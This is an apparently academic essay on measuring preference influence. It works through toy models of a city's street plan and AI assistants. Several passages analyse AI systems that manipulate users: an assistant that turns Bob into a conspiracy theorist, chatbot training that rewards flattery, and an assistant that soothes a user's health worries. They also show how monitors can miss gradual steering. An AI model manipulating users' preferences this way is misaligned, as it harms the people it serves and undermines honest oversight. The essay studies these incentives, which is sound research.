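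Druckman uses "manipulation" to mean moving people's preferences against their own interests, so detecting it requires knowing what those interests are. One well-known proposal is to ask what people would want if they were fully informed. But most citizens know little about politics, and the shortcuts they rely on instead can mislead them. Researchers also disagree about how to measure political knowledge, and the results can change a lot when a survey replaces open questions with multiple choice. Most political information reaches people through the media and other people, so it isn't independent of the influence that worries Druckman.

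Another proposal is to trust consistent opinions, meaning that someone's view on one issue helps predict their view on another. Politicians also affect consistency, because citizens' opinions become more consistent when parties move further apart and the media report it. Strong opinions also encourage motivated reasoning, which is accepting evidence that suits you and resisting the rest. In Druckman's example, a supporter of George W. Bush hears that Bush misled voters about the Iraq war. He may decide that the story is false, or that it shows leadership in a crisis, and end up supporting Bush more. A measure that gave extra weight to consistent opinions could therefore favour the voters least responsive to evidence.

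Disch and Druckman agree that there is no public opinion free of influence for a government to follow. This weakens the case for holding preferences fixed at a supposedly authentic starting value, but it is not a reason to credit a government for following opinion it has produced.

### A measuring rod that changes length

Economists who judge policies by people's preferences have the same difficulty. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares it to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's length. He thinks the rod can still be useful if we know how it changes.

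Let ρ(x) stand for the preferences that a person settles into after living with x for long enough, where x is normally a basket of goods but could also be a city. Preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if the following holds for every x and y:

if y is better than x according to ρ(x), then y is better than x according to ρ(y)

The same must hold for "at least as good as". His example is someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris to Berlin once she has moved there and got used to it. This notion differs from Elster's because it describes how preferences change and doesn't require that they have narrowed to fit what is available. People whose preferences never change also satisfy the condition.

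The condition also allows a person to prefer Berlin when she is used to Berlin and Paris when she is used to Paris. Neither move is then an improvement, and it seems a policy-maker can only advise her to stay where she is. Von Weizsäcker's solution is to look for smaller steps that form an improvement sequence. In such a sequence, the person prefers each new situation to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier situation gave her.

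Here is a small example with invented numbers. A resident who is used to giving cars h% of the street scores a street with x% for cars as

U(x; h) = −x − (x − h)²/20

The first term means that she likes streets with fewer cars, and the second that she dislikes sudden change. She is used to 70%, which she scores at −70. An immediate cut to 20% would score −20 − 125 = −145, so she refuses it. A cut to 60% scores −60 − 5 = −65, so she accepts. Once she is used to 60%, her score for it rises to −60, and a cut to 50% scores −55. Five such cuts take her to 20%, and she welcomes each one. She would refuse every step back, since it would bring more cars and a change she dislikes.

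Von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain assumptions, no improvement sequence returns to where it began if preferences are adaptive. The proof is short if satisfaction can be given a numerical score and a situation scores highest with someone who is used to it. Each change the person accepts raises her score, and getting used to the change cannot lower it. In the example, the score rises from −70 to −65, −60, −55 and so on, so it can never return to −70.

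Without such numbers, he needs further assumptions, including that preferences vary continuously and that people always want more of the goods. His counterexample shows why adaptive preferences alone are not enough.

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and the preferences are adaptive because someone who moves from A to B still prefers B to A afterwards. But once she has B she wants C, and once she has C she wants A, so she could cycle forever and approve of every move.

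Conversely, a second theorem shows that preferences are adaptive if no improvement sequence runs in a circle and what people buy in the long run at given prices doesn't depend on their original tastes. Under these conditions, there is a fixed ranking V that puts y above x exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. In the example of the resident, V is −x, so fewer cars are better. V thus provides a fixed standard for comparing outcomes even as preferences change. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) also connects adaptive preferences with stable institutions that people regard as legitimate.

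His two-good example shows what an analyst misses by freezing tastes. Let z be the ratio in which someone uses the two goods, say bus trips per car trip, and let p be the price of a bus trip relative to a car trip. Demand is

z = b·w^μ·p^(−1/γ)

where w is a weighted average of past values of z, μ is the strength of habit, γ governs the response to price, and b is a constant. Take b = 1, μ = ½ and γ = 2, and start with p, w and z all at 1. If the relative price of bus trips falls to a quarter, z doubles to 2 at once. As the person gets used to the bus, w rises, and z eventually reaches 4. With tastes frozen, the analyst would find only a third of the long-run rise.

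Residents of the model city went from wanting 70% of the street for cars to wanting 26%. Surprisingly, no part of this change is an improvement sequence if they rank street plans by how close they come to what they currently want. At step 1 they want 65%, and the council cuts the share for cars from 60% to 56%. The mismatch falls from 10 points to 9, but it would have fallen to 5 if the council had left the street alone. The same thing happens at every later step, so the change is an example of circular responsiveness, in which residents always prefer the street they have just lost.

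If the planners are instead perfectly obedient (a = 1) and the campaign is unchanged, residents' wishes fall from 70% to 66% in the first step, the council follows, and residents prefer the new street to the old one. Every step passes the test for improvement, and after twenty steps residents want 29% and have it, even though the campaign caused all of this change. The test therefore detects a system that changes the outcome before people's wishes change, but misses one that changes their wishes first.

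Von Weizsäcker doesn't claim that his theorems cover the second case. His 2013 paper considers only preferences changed by a person's own past consumption and leaves influence by other people for later work, where he accepts it as legitimate if the influences compete and nobody holds a monopoly. That condition may be sensible, but applying it requires examining where the preferences came from, which this approach had seemed able to avoid.

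### Cigarettes, piano lessons and informed choice

Von Weizsäcker also assumes, in what he calls the Improvement Axiom, that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for learning to play the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. A smoker may want each cigarette more than the last, which fits the definition of adaptive preferences quite well, but a non-smoker who could foresee the whole path might still refuse to start. Vanberg also notes that the axiom is about preferences between whole paths, while the rest of the theory compares one situation with another.

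His other main objection is that the fixed ranking V could justify coercion. V ranks a street with 20% for cars above one with 70%, although the resident in the example refuses to move from 70% to 20% in one step. A policy-maker who trusted V might conclude that she is mistaken and impose the change, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. This would be a bad result for a measure of influence, because the council would get credit for overruling her.

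The economist Viktor Vanberg suggests that someone who values freedom of choice doesn't need such a ranking. Under what he calls choice individualism, it matters that people choose for themselves, and it doesn't matter which option is truly better for them. Preferences can then change in any way, adaptive or not. This is probably the simplest defence of letting preferences respond to outcomes, since a person can choose only with the preferences she has now.

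Viktor Vanberg requires that choices be voluntary and informed, but being informed may achieve less than he hopes. Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked patients with terminal illnesses to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. Among patients whose form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when neither box was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that they had assigned the forms at random, and let them change their answers. Only 2 of 132 did. Telling patients about the influence did very little to undo it, though some may have been content with either option.

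### Bob and the long horizon

Letting preferences respond becomes riskier when an AI system uses the running match as its goal. Carroll and colleagues examine this with the same Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process in which they studied initial preferences. The real-time objective scores every step by what the person wants at that step:

maximise the expected sum, over all steps t, of R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

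The final-reward objective scores every step by what the person wants at the end, after H steps:

maximise the expected sum, over all steps t, of R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

We could judge a moment by the preferences a person has at the time or by the ones they have later, and both options have some merit. The person who lives through a moment seems the right judge of it, but people often judge better in hindsight.

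The problem arises when an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't want conspiracy theories at first, so he scores the first batch at −100. That batch converts him, and he scores each later one at +100. The table gives the totals, assuming leaving him alone scores zero.

| Number of steps | Total under the real-time objective | Total under the final-reward objective |
|---|---|---|
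| 1 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob breaks even after two steps and becomes worthwhile at the third. Under the final-reward objective, converting him is worthwhile immediately, because that objective uses his new preferences to score even the batch that converted him and doesn't count his original objection.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the real-time objective. It applies to a person with two possible sets of preferences whom the system can switch from the first to the second, with no way back and no element of chance. Compare the best average score per step that the system could get without ever switching the person, as judged by the original preferences, with an average it could get after the switch, as judged by the new ones. If the second average is higher by some fixed margin, then over a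 long enough horizon every optimal policy involves influencing the person. The cost of the switch is limited, while the gain keeps growing. If the switch costs 1,000 points and brings in one extra point per step afterwards, it pays for itself after 1,000 steps. (Bob's case doesn't strictly meet the conditions, since he recovers if the assistant leaves him alone.)

Shortening the planning horizon does not reliably help. In another example, clickbait scores well today but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because of clickbait.

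Existing systems partly resemble both objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard method for training chatbots similar to the final-reward objective, because it asks people to compare answers after reading them. This method can reward an answer for winning the reader over by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by leaving things out. Carroll and colleagues also describe a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her later satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health, and she ends up truly satisfied with her fast food.

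The fact that a measurement isn't a goal helped defend the held-fixed test, but it isn't enough to defend the running match. The running match can mislead even if nobody is maximising Bob's satisfaction, because a monitor who added up his scores would conclude that converting him was better than leaving him alone.

The feedback test does better with Bob. The assistant keeps showing him conspiracy theories whether he starts out believing them or opposing them, and it converts him if he opposes them. His starting preference has no influence on what he sees, and the test gives zero.

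### What a falling score can mean

Unfortunately, the test would also give zero if the assistant were teaching Bob the piano. He might score his first lesson at −100 and, once he loves playing, every later one at +100. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that changing the story while keeping the same mathematics can make an influence look desirable. Some assistants, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist largely to change the people who use them.

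In the city, too, people's starting opinions are supposed to stop mattering as they learn, so accurate leaflets about traffic and asthma lower the feedback score just as an equally persuasive dishonest campaign would.

A high score isn't necessarily a good sign either. Suppose an assistant talks residents out of any doubts about their original view, so they never change it. In the model, r is then 1 and the score stays at 0.8 as long as the assistant keeps doing this. Under the feedback test, people whom a system has locked into their views therefore appear more influential than people who have learned something.

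Distinguishing learning from manipulation requires a different experiment, which changes either the facts or the number the planners favour. Suppose traffic turned out to cause half as much asthma as the residents had thought, while the planners still favoured 20%. Residents learning from the evidence would settle on a different number, while those following the planners' campaign would still end up near 20%. If the planners changed their favourite and the facts stayed the same, only the residents following the campaign should change their number. Such an experiment would be difficult to run in a real city, and some preferences, such as how much quiet is worth compared with a parking space, have no matching fact to change.

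## The case for comparing with what people would have wanted without the influence

Suppose residents would have become less supportive of cars without any campaign. A long-running study links traffic to asthma, and parents discuss it at the school gate. This alone would slowly move support from 70% of the street's residents towards 40%, but the planners' campaign pushes it further, towards 20%. The held-fixed test leaves out both changes, and the feedback test combines them in one low score. A baseline path, the course that preferences would have taken without a specified influence, separates them, so that only the part of the change caused by that influence counts as steering.

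The analyst removes one influence and asks what difference it made. Residents in the comparison world still have parents, neighbours and newspapers, so the comparison doesn't require a public opinion free of all influence, which Disch and Druckman had good reason to think doesn't exist. A drug trial similarly tests the effect of one drug without removing everything else that affects patients.

### A city that was changing its mind anyway

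The two-equation model needs one more term to show this. Let g be the rate at which residents learn from sources the council doesn't control, and let 40 be the figure this learning leads them towards.

p(t+1) = (1−c−s−g)·p(t) + c·y(t) + s·m + g·40

Set g to 0.05 and keep the other numbers (a = 0.8, c = 0.1, s = 0.08, m = 20). The outcome y(t) is then 0.8·p(t) + 4, and putting that into the equation gives

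p(t+1) = 0.85·p(t) + 4

For the baseline path, remove everything that pulls towards 20. Nobody runs a campaign, and the planners build exactly what residents ask for, so residents have nothing to get used to. Only the learning remains. If q(t) is what residents want in this comparison city,

q(t+1) = 0.95·q(t) + 2

Both cities start at 70.

| Step | Outcome y | Current preference p | Baseline path q | Steering (q − p, before rounding) |
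|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40.7 | 45.9 | 63.2 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 58.0 | 22.8 |
| 15 | 28.4 | 30.5 | 53.9 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 22.4 |

At step 20, residents have 26.7% of the street for cars and want 28.3%. Their wishes have moved about 42 points, of which about 19 would have happened anyway and about 22 are due to steering. After step 15, the effect of steering shrinks slightly because wishes in the comparison city are still slowly falling. It never disappears, because residents would eventually settle at 40% in the comparison city and 26.7% in the steered one.

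The baseline also makes sense of the feedback test, which gives this city a dismal 0.031. The score is a product of three numbers:

0.8 × 0.95²⁰ × (0.85/0.95)²⁰ = 0.8 × 0.358 × 0.108 = 0.031

Suppose residents in two versions of the city start 10 points apart. After twenty steps, their own learning would have narrowed the difference to 3.6 points. The campaign and the streets narrow it further, to about 0.4 points, and the planners pass on 80% of that. The planners' responsiveness is therefore 0.8. The residents' own learning leaves a fraction of 0.358 of the original difference, and the outside shaping leaves 0.108 of that remainder. Someone worried about lost influence should worry mostly about the 0.108. A low fraction for the residents' own learning would be good news if the study is sound.

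The split depends slightly on the order. Letting the outside shaping act first and the learning second gives 0.122 and 0.319, with the same product. Either order is possible, but starting with the learning is the natural choice if the question is what the system added to a course people were already on.

The factors also leave out direction. Suppose the planners and their campaign favoured 40% instead of 20%. All three numbers would be unchanged, yet residents would want 41.2% at step 20, roughly where they were heading anyway. Without the campaign, they would have taken about 63 steps to get there. The baseline comparison counts this as 9.6 points of steering at step 20 and almost none at step 100. Whether speeding up a change that was already under way should count as steering is debatable, but the baseline comparison does distinguish this campaign from the original one.

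### Without what?

All of this depends on the no-influence condition, which specifies what the system does, or what replaces it, in the comparison world. There are three main candidates for this condition.

The simplest baseline is a snapshot of what people wanted before exposure. Anyone can record one without estimating what people would have wanted without the influence. But comparing with a snapshot counts all later learning as steering, so it is a poor baseline for any system people use for years.

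Another option is to compare with how people's wants would have changed without the system, as in the table above. This allows for learning, but the analyst must again decide whether getting used to the planners' streets counts as steering. If it doesn't, the comparison city keeps the same planners, its residents end up wanting 42.7%, and the campaign accounts for only 14 points.

The last candidate is the path under an acceptable substitute for the influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest in *Constructive Alignment* that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor. A pupil who comes to love geometry has changed a great deal since the first lesson, and much more than they would have without lessons, but neither fact is a good reason to object to the tutor. It is more useful to know whether the AI tutor changes the pupil more than a good teacher would, or in a different direction. In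 the city, the substitute could be a public information office that explains the asthma study well enough to double the rate of learning, while the planners do as residents wish.

| Comparison | What residents would want at step 20 | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from before the campaign | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| No campaign, obedient planners | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| No campaign, same planners | 42.7 | 14.3 |
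| Information office, obedient planners | 43.6 | 15.3 |

The substitute baseline is the most sensible standard when a system's job is to change people, but it is also the easiest to abuse. If the council declares last year's campaign acceptable and this year's is identical, measured steering falls to zero. Kanwal and Tran say that culture and a person's stage of development affect which baseline is appropriate. They are surely right, so two analysts with the same data but different ideas of a good teacher will report different amounts of steering.

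With software, too, the analyst has to decide what counts as part of the system. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what an AI system does from the interaction structure around it, which is how designers have set it up to present information, frame options and ask for input. Their measure of influence compares two policies for the AI, so if a video app plays the next clip automatically in both worlds, the comparison will miss autoplay's effect on people's tastes. To measure that effect, the analyst also has to change the app's design in the comparison world.

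### Natural reward evolution

Carroll and colleagues base their definition of influence on the do-nothing version of the baseline. They assume the AI system has an inaction policy, under which it always takes an action that does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that a person would go through under that policy. It is a distribution because a person's life could go in many directions even if the system does nothing.

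A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This second definition is quite demanding, because the objective creates no incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the person's natural evolution alone. A system might still pick an optimal policy that influences the person.

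The baseline can then become part of the system's goal, and Carroll and colleagues examine two ways to do this. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system:

maximise the expected sum, over all steps t and all cognitive states θ, of P(θ_t = θ | inaction) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Each possible set of preferences counts in proportion to the probability that the person would hold it at that step if the system did nothing. The constrained objective, like the real-time objective, scores each step by the preferences the person actually has, but it permits only policies under which those preferences change exactly as they would have if the system did nothing.

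Bob and Derek show the difference. Suppose Bob starts out believing conspiracy theories but would lose interest after one step if left alone. With the earlier scores of plus or minus 100 per batch, and zero for leaving him alone, the objectives recommend the following.

| Objective | Bob, who starts as a believer | Derek, who longs to be a poet and would hate it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Keep showing him conspiracy theories | Talk him into poetry and keep him there |
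| Natural shifts | Show him one more batch, then stop | Talk him into poetry and keep him there |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The natural-shifts objective avoids the lock-in that the initial-reward objective causes, because from the second step onwards it scores outcomes by the preferences Bob would have had after losing interest. It doesn't help Derek, though. Without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the objective keeps scoring outcomes by that ambition while the real Derek is miserable. A feed with this objective could also keep choosing clickbait, because the objective uses the preferences of a user who had never seen clickbait and still trusted the feed. The real user's disillusionment would not affect the score.

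A related problem arises in the city, where a council that followed the natural-shifts objective would give cars 50.8% of the street at step 20, even if residents now wanted 28.3% and could explain why. That seems a strange way to respect them. As with the held-fixed test, a baseline that is useful for measuring steering can be a bad objective.

The constrained objective protects Derek, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing. Under both objectives, the AI also forgoes helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway, and Carroll and colleagues point out that those preferences needn't be good.

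Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a rule that lets an assistant change a person's preferences but compares the outcomes with inaction. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative is better by some of those preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

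Bob's original self objects to every batch of conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes. Unfortunately, the rule also rejects the piano lessons that Bob hated at first, because they have the same mathematical structure. Kanwal and Tran complain that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge how conservative it is, and reply that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

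### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on AI systems. One of them, bounded influence, permits some influence but limits its amount. They treat changes in preferences as normal and are concerned about large or rapid changes driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave people worse off.

They compare the preferences expected under the system's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

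Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Here d is some measure of distance, and the choice of d depends on how the analyst represents preferences. For street space it can simply be the number of percentage points. Two limits apply:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

B is the limit on total divergence over the whole period, and δ_max is the limit at any one time. In the city, when the comparison removes all pull towards 20, the total over steps 0 to 20 is about 396 and the largest single value is about 23.5. A regulator who set B at 400 and δ_max at 25 would let the campaign run. If either limit were a little tighter, the council would have to scale the campaign back.

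Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as one on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. If δ_max is 10, a system can move someone from 10 points above the baseline to 10 points below it in a single step without exceeding the limit. But a system that moves someone away from the baseline by only one point per step exceeds it at step 11. An actual speed limit would cap how much the gap changes from one step to the next. The campaign changes the gap most in the first step, when residents fall 5 points behind the baseline.

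Limiting the total is odd in a different way, because a lasting change keeps using up the budget. Someone who stays one point away from the baseline for a hundred steps uses as much of it as someone who stays ten points away for ten steps. A piano teacher whose pupil plays for life would eventually exceed any fixed budget B. This might be right for a harmful influence, which does more damage the longer it lasts, but it penalizes teachers whose lessons last.

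Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence that could shift someone in either direction. For example, a recommender might leave a moderate reader at 90 or 10 with equal probability, when they would otherwise have stayed at 50. The average is 50 either way, so Δ is zero. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this influence because it compares whole distributions. But it only detects whether influence occurred, not how much, so a system that shifted someone very slightly would fail it just as Bob's assistant does. A distance between whole distributions would detect shifts in either direction and also measure their size. Kanwal and Tran mention such distances for people whose preferences an analyst represents as probabilities.

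Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline has limits. It suits preventing manipulation, but some people are already on a path that harms them or others, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. If an app helps smokers quit, for example, the baseline is that its users go on wanting cigarettes, so the better the app works, the more of its budget it uses. Kanwal and Tran conclude that deciding which changes count as improvements requires further moral commitments, which they want designers to state openly.

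### Teaching, guarding and doing nothing

Harms's corrigibility score has the same problem, because one of its two factors is how similar the user's values are to what they would have been if the system had done nothing. The similarity is 1 when the two distributions of values are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

Teaching lowers this score, so, as Harms himself points out, the formula discourages an AI from helping people update their values in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking to them about the history of philosophy. It could also reward brainwashing. If a user has already changed their mind because of something they learned from the AI, the AI can raise the similarity again by making them forget it.

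A critic of the proposal added that an AI with this goal couldn't protect people from manipulation by others. Suppose the council's campaign is already running, and residents ask an AI to block it. The AI blocks it and gets the planners to obey the residents, who then want 50.8% at step 20. Had the AI done nothing, they would have wanted 28.3%, so by Harms's comparison the AI has steered them by 22 points. Harms agreed, and thought the problem went further, because the AI also couldn't give people tools to defend themselves, and in the extreme case it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

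The critic also asked what the world would be like if the AI did nothing. This is fairly clear over a minute but not over ten years. If an expensive AI sat idle, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, then the baseline includes those changes, and the real AI has a reason to make the same ones. Harms had raised this possibility himself.

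Harms replies that the comparison should cover only a single time step. He imagines an AI that consults a quantum coin every minute and freezes for that minute with a probability of one in 10³⁰. The baseline is then what the user would value if the AI froze now, which is roughly what they already value. An AI judged this way could build its user a fortress against propaganda on request. Over the years, the user's values might move far from what they would have been without any AI, even though no single minute would have made much difference. He still calls the formula he had published obviously inadequate.

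The shorter comparison deals with the replacement machine and gives the AI far less reason to undo old lessons. In the city, however, it would make the campaign look milder over time, because each comparison starts from the previous step's preferences, however they came about. If all the pull towards 20 paused for one step, residents' wishes would differ by 5 points at the start but by only 0.8 points at step 20, when there is little left to change. A monitor who looked only at the latest step would find almost nothing wrong, even though residents would be 22 points away from where they would have been without the influence.

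Short steps therefore allow both gradual teaching and gradual manipulation. Harms suspects that looking only at the present may be too extreme, and suggests smoothing the comparison over time so that the AI also tries not to manipulate its user's past and future selves. How much smoothing would be enough is an open question. A one-year window would catch more of the campaign but would also bring back some of the objections about philosophy lessons.

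### When the influence is everywhere

Baselines work best for small influences. If a leaflet moves residents' wishes by half a point, it hardly matters whether the analyst judges the streets by what people wanted before or after reading it. The choice matters a great deal in the city at step 20, where the same policy can look like a success or a failure because the streets are 1.7 points from ideal by residents' current preferences and 24 points from ideal by their baseline preferences.

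Climate policy raises this problem even without AI or propaganda. It has to run for decades, so people have time to get used to new ways of travelling and eating. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (2022) argues that if policies change people's preferences for active travel and plant-based diets, the net benefits of the transition to zero emissions could be larger. An economist who valued the transition using the tastes people would have had without it would miss those extra benefits, but using the new tastes would credit the policy for changing people's tastes in its favour.

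Supporters of a baseline can say that they mean to withhold credit for satisfying tastes that a policy helped create. But the people with the baseline tastes will never exist. The people who live in the low-carbon city will have come to like cycling, and it seems odd to tell them that their city is a disappointment because they might have preferred driving. Reporting steering as a separate number is easier to defend than using baseline tastes to judge outcomes, because it records that a policy helped produce the cyclists' satisfaction without discounting that satisfaction.

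The comparison world also becomes harder to describe as the influence grows. It is fairly easy to describe a classroom with a teacher and no chatbot, but a society without AI in any school, newsroom or office for twenty years would have different jobs, different politicians and some different inhabitants. Whoever makes the comparison has to decide what would have replaced the AI, and each answer gives a different baseline. People also have opinions about things that wouldn't exist in the comparison world, such as how their AI assistant should behave, so there may be no baseline preference to compare those opinions with.

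Measuring influences one at a time can also understate their combined effect. If the city's campaign is split into two equal campaigns by different firms, each has a persuasion rate of 0.04. If one firm stops and everything else stays the same, residents want 33.1% at step 20 instead of 28.3%, so that firm is responsible for 4.7 points of steering. The same is true of the other firm, for a total of 9.4 points. But if both stop, residents want 42.7%, a difference of 14.3 points. Measuring the firms separately misses about a third of the steering because each campaign partly makes up for the other's absence. A regulator who audited AI systems one at a time could therefore find each fairly harmless even though together they moved the public a long way. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare with a world that has none of them, which would be much harder to describe.

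## The case for judging how preferences were formed, or for measuring options instead

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores each nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and she then scores each nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Carroll and colleagues note that this case is mathematically the same as their original version of Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let an assistant convert Bob, and no rule that uses only the scores can give both answers.

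Two other approaches use different information. One looks at how people came to want what they now want, and the other measures what they could get, regardless of what they want.

### Tests for a changed preference

The fox neither chose nor noticed the process that put him off grapes. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is within reach, and with learning, in which they try something and find out what it is like. Adaptation tends to reverse when the options change back, while learning does not. That suggests a test:

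*Reopen the closed option. If the person goes back to wanting it, the earlier change was probably adaptation.*

Suppose the council credibly offered to give cars back 70% of the street. Residents who had resigned themselves to narrow roads would want wide ones again, while those who had discovered that they like a quiet street would refuse. The council would have to ask before rebuilding anything, because a year of wide roads might get people used to them. The test also misses persuasion, since a campaign can change minds while every street plan stays available, leaving the tester no option to restore.

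Tests of reflective endorsement ask whether people would stand by a preference if they thought about where it came from. Bernard Williams gives a well-known version in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which he calls the critical theory test. He had in mind people who accept an arrangement that puts them at a disadvantage, perhaps because those who benefit from it taught them to. He asks whether they would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. For a preference, the test becomes:

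*Explain to the person how they came to want this. If they would then stop wanting it, discount it.*

Suppose residents learn that the planners settled on 20% before writing the traffic leaflets. A resident who had checked the asthma figures might not mind, but one who had been won over by a staged photograph might.

People may endorse too many influences, though. Nearly all the patients in the study by Halpern and colleagues stood by their choice of care after learning about the default. An influence can also change the judgement that people later use to assess it. In Carroll and colleagues' story, the woman whose assistant soothed her worries about fast food ends up endorsing what it did, though her earlier self might have found it horrifying. In the philosopher John Christman's version of the test, an influence fails if the earlier person would have resisted the change had she watched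 it happening. The assistant fails this test, but Diana's trainer may fail it too, because Diana objects to every nudge when she is tired.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a change to the mathematics of their model that might help. Each set of preferences now assigns scores only to what the system does and what happens in the outside world, but it could also assign scores to moves from one set of preferences to another. Tired Diana might then rate a nudge at −100 but becoming energetic at +500, while Bob would rate becoming a conspiracy theorist very badly, so the model would distinguish the two cases. Somebody would still have to find out these ratings, and an assistant could try to influence them too.

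Serene Khader thinks that accounts based on autonomy look for the problem in the wrong place. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about development work, where some women put up with deprivation for reasons they understand perfectly well. A woman may eat last and least because demanding more would cost her the protection of her family. She has thought about it and would endorse her choice. Calling her incapable of choosing for herself would be insulting as well as false. Khader bases her account on flourishing instead, and calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

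*It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably change it under better conditions and after talking it over.*

These tests can disagree about the same person, as three cases show.

| Changed preference | Elster | Williams | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident stops wanting to drive because the road is closed, and would want to again if it reopened | Suspect | Depends on what she says when she learns why | Acceptable |
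| A false leaflet turns a resident against cars while every plan stays open | Not adaptation | Suspect | Acceptable |
| A woman wants only a small share of the food, and knows why | Probably acceptable | Acceptable | Suspect |

Khader's column shows why her account would be a poor general measure of influence. People can flourish whether a city gives cars 26% or 70% of the street, so either preference would pass her test, however residents came to hold it. She designed the test to help development workers decide when to question what people say they want, and it seems better than the others for that purpose.

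### Who gets to discount a preference?

All these tests let somebody decide that what another person wants doesn't fully count. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry about Diana. Somebody could call her energetic self her higher self and nudge her towards what that self wants, but she may have good reasons for wanting to stay on the couch. A council could do more damage with the same reasoning, by dismissing every objection to its bus lanes as a habit that car advertisements created.

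Defenders of the tests can reply that discounting a preference as evidence doesn't mean overriding it. A monitor can record that a campaign produced much of the support for a street plan, and the council can still follow the vote. The tests also needn't give an outsider the last word. Williams leaves the judgment to the people concerned, once they know the history. Khader wants development workers to discuss a suspect preference with the people who hold it and to be ready to find that they misjudged it. Elster's test does need an outside judge, but offering people an option that was closed to them takes nothing away from them.

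I think these replies answer most of the objection, but they don't address whose preferences to test. An analyst who questions only the preferences that have changed accepts the old ones without testing them. Residents who still want 70% of the street for cars may want that because of decades of advertising, so a fair test would examine their preferences too. Testing everyone's history would be expensive and intrusive, and whoever collected that much information about how people change their minds could use it to influence them.

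### Counting what people could have

Measuring options avoids asking people to explain their wants. Amartya Sen distrusted reports of satisfaction for a practical reason. He cites a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group.

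Sen proposes looking at functionings, which are things a person can be or do, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings open to them. In a simplified form of his notation from *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), it is

Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X, f in F }

X contains the bundles of goods the person could obtain, c(x) lists the useful characteristics of a bundle x, and F contains the ways the person can use those characteristics. For example, a bicycle provides transport only to someone who can ride it. People with the same functionings can have different capabilities. Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten.

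Martha Nussbaum's version of the approach lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and she argues that a decent society brings everyone up to a threshold in each. Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion. In both versions, people cannot expand their capabilities just by being content with what they have.

Philip Pettit defends a similar conclusion about freedom in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Building on an argument by Isaiah Berlin, he concludes that you are free only if the options you don't prefer are open too. If freedom only required that nobody block the option you prefer, a prisoner who wants to leave could become free by talking himself into preferring his cell, which Pettit considers absurd. A Stoic might accept that the prisoner has freed himself. That could be a reasonable view of peace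 of mind, but it doesn't work for influence, because the prisoner has no more say over the door than before.

Pettit then makes the same kind of argument about flattery. If freedom only required all the doors to be open, the prisoner could free himself by flattering the guard into unlocking them. The guard could still lock them again at will, so Pettit thinks freedom also requires that nobody has the power to lock them. This is the republican idea of freedom behind Oberman's guaranteed value.

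### Power in bits

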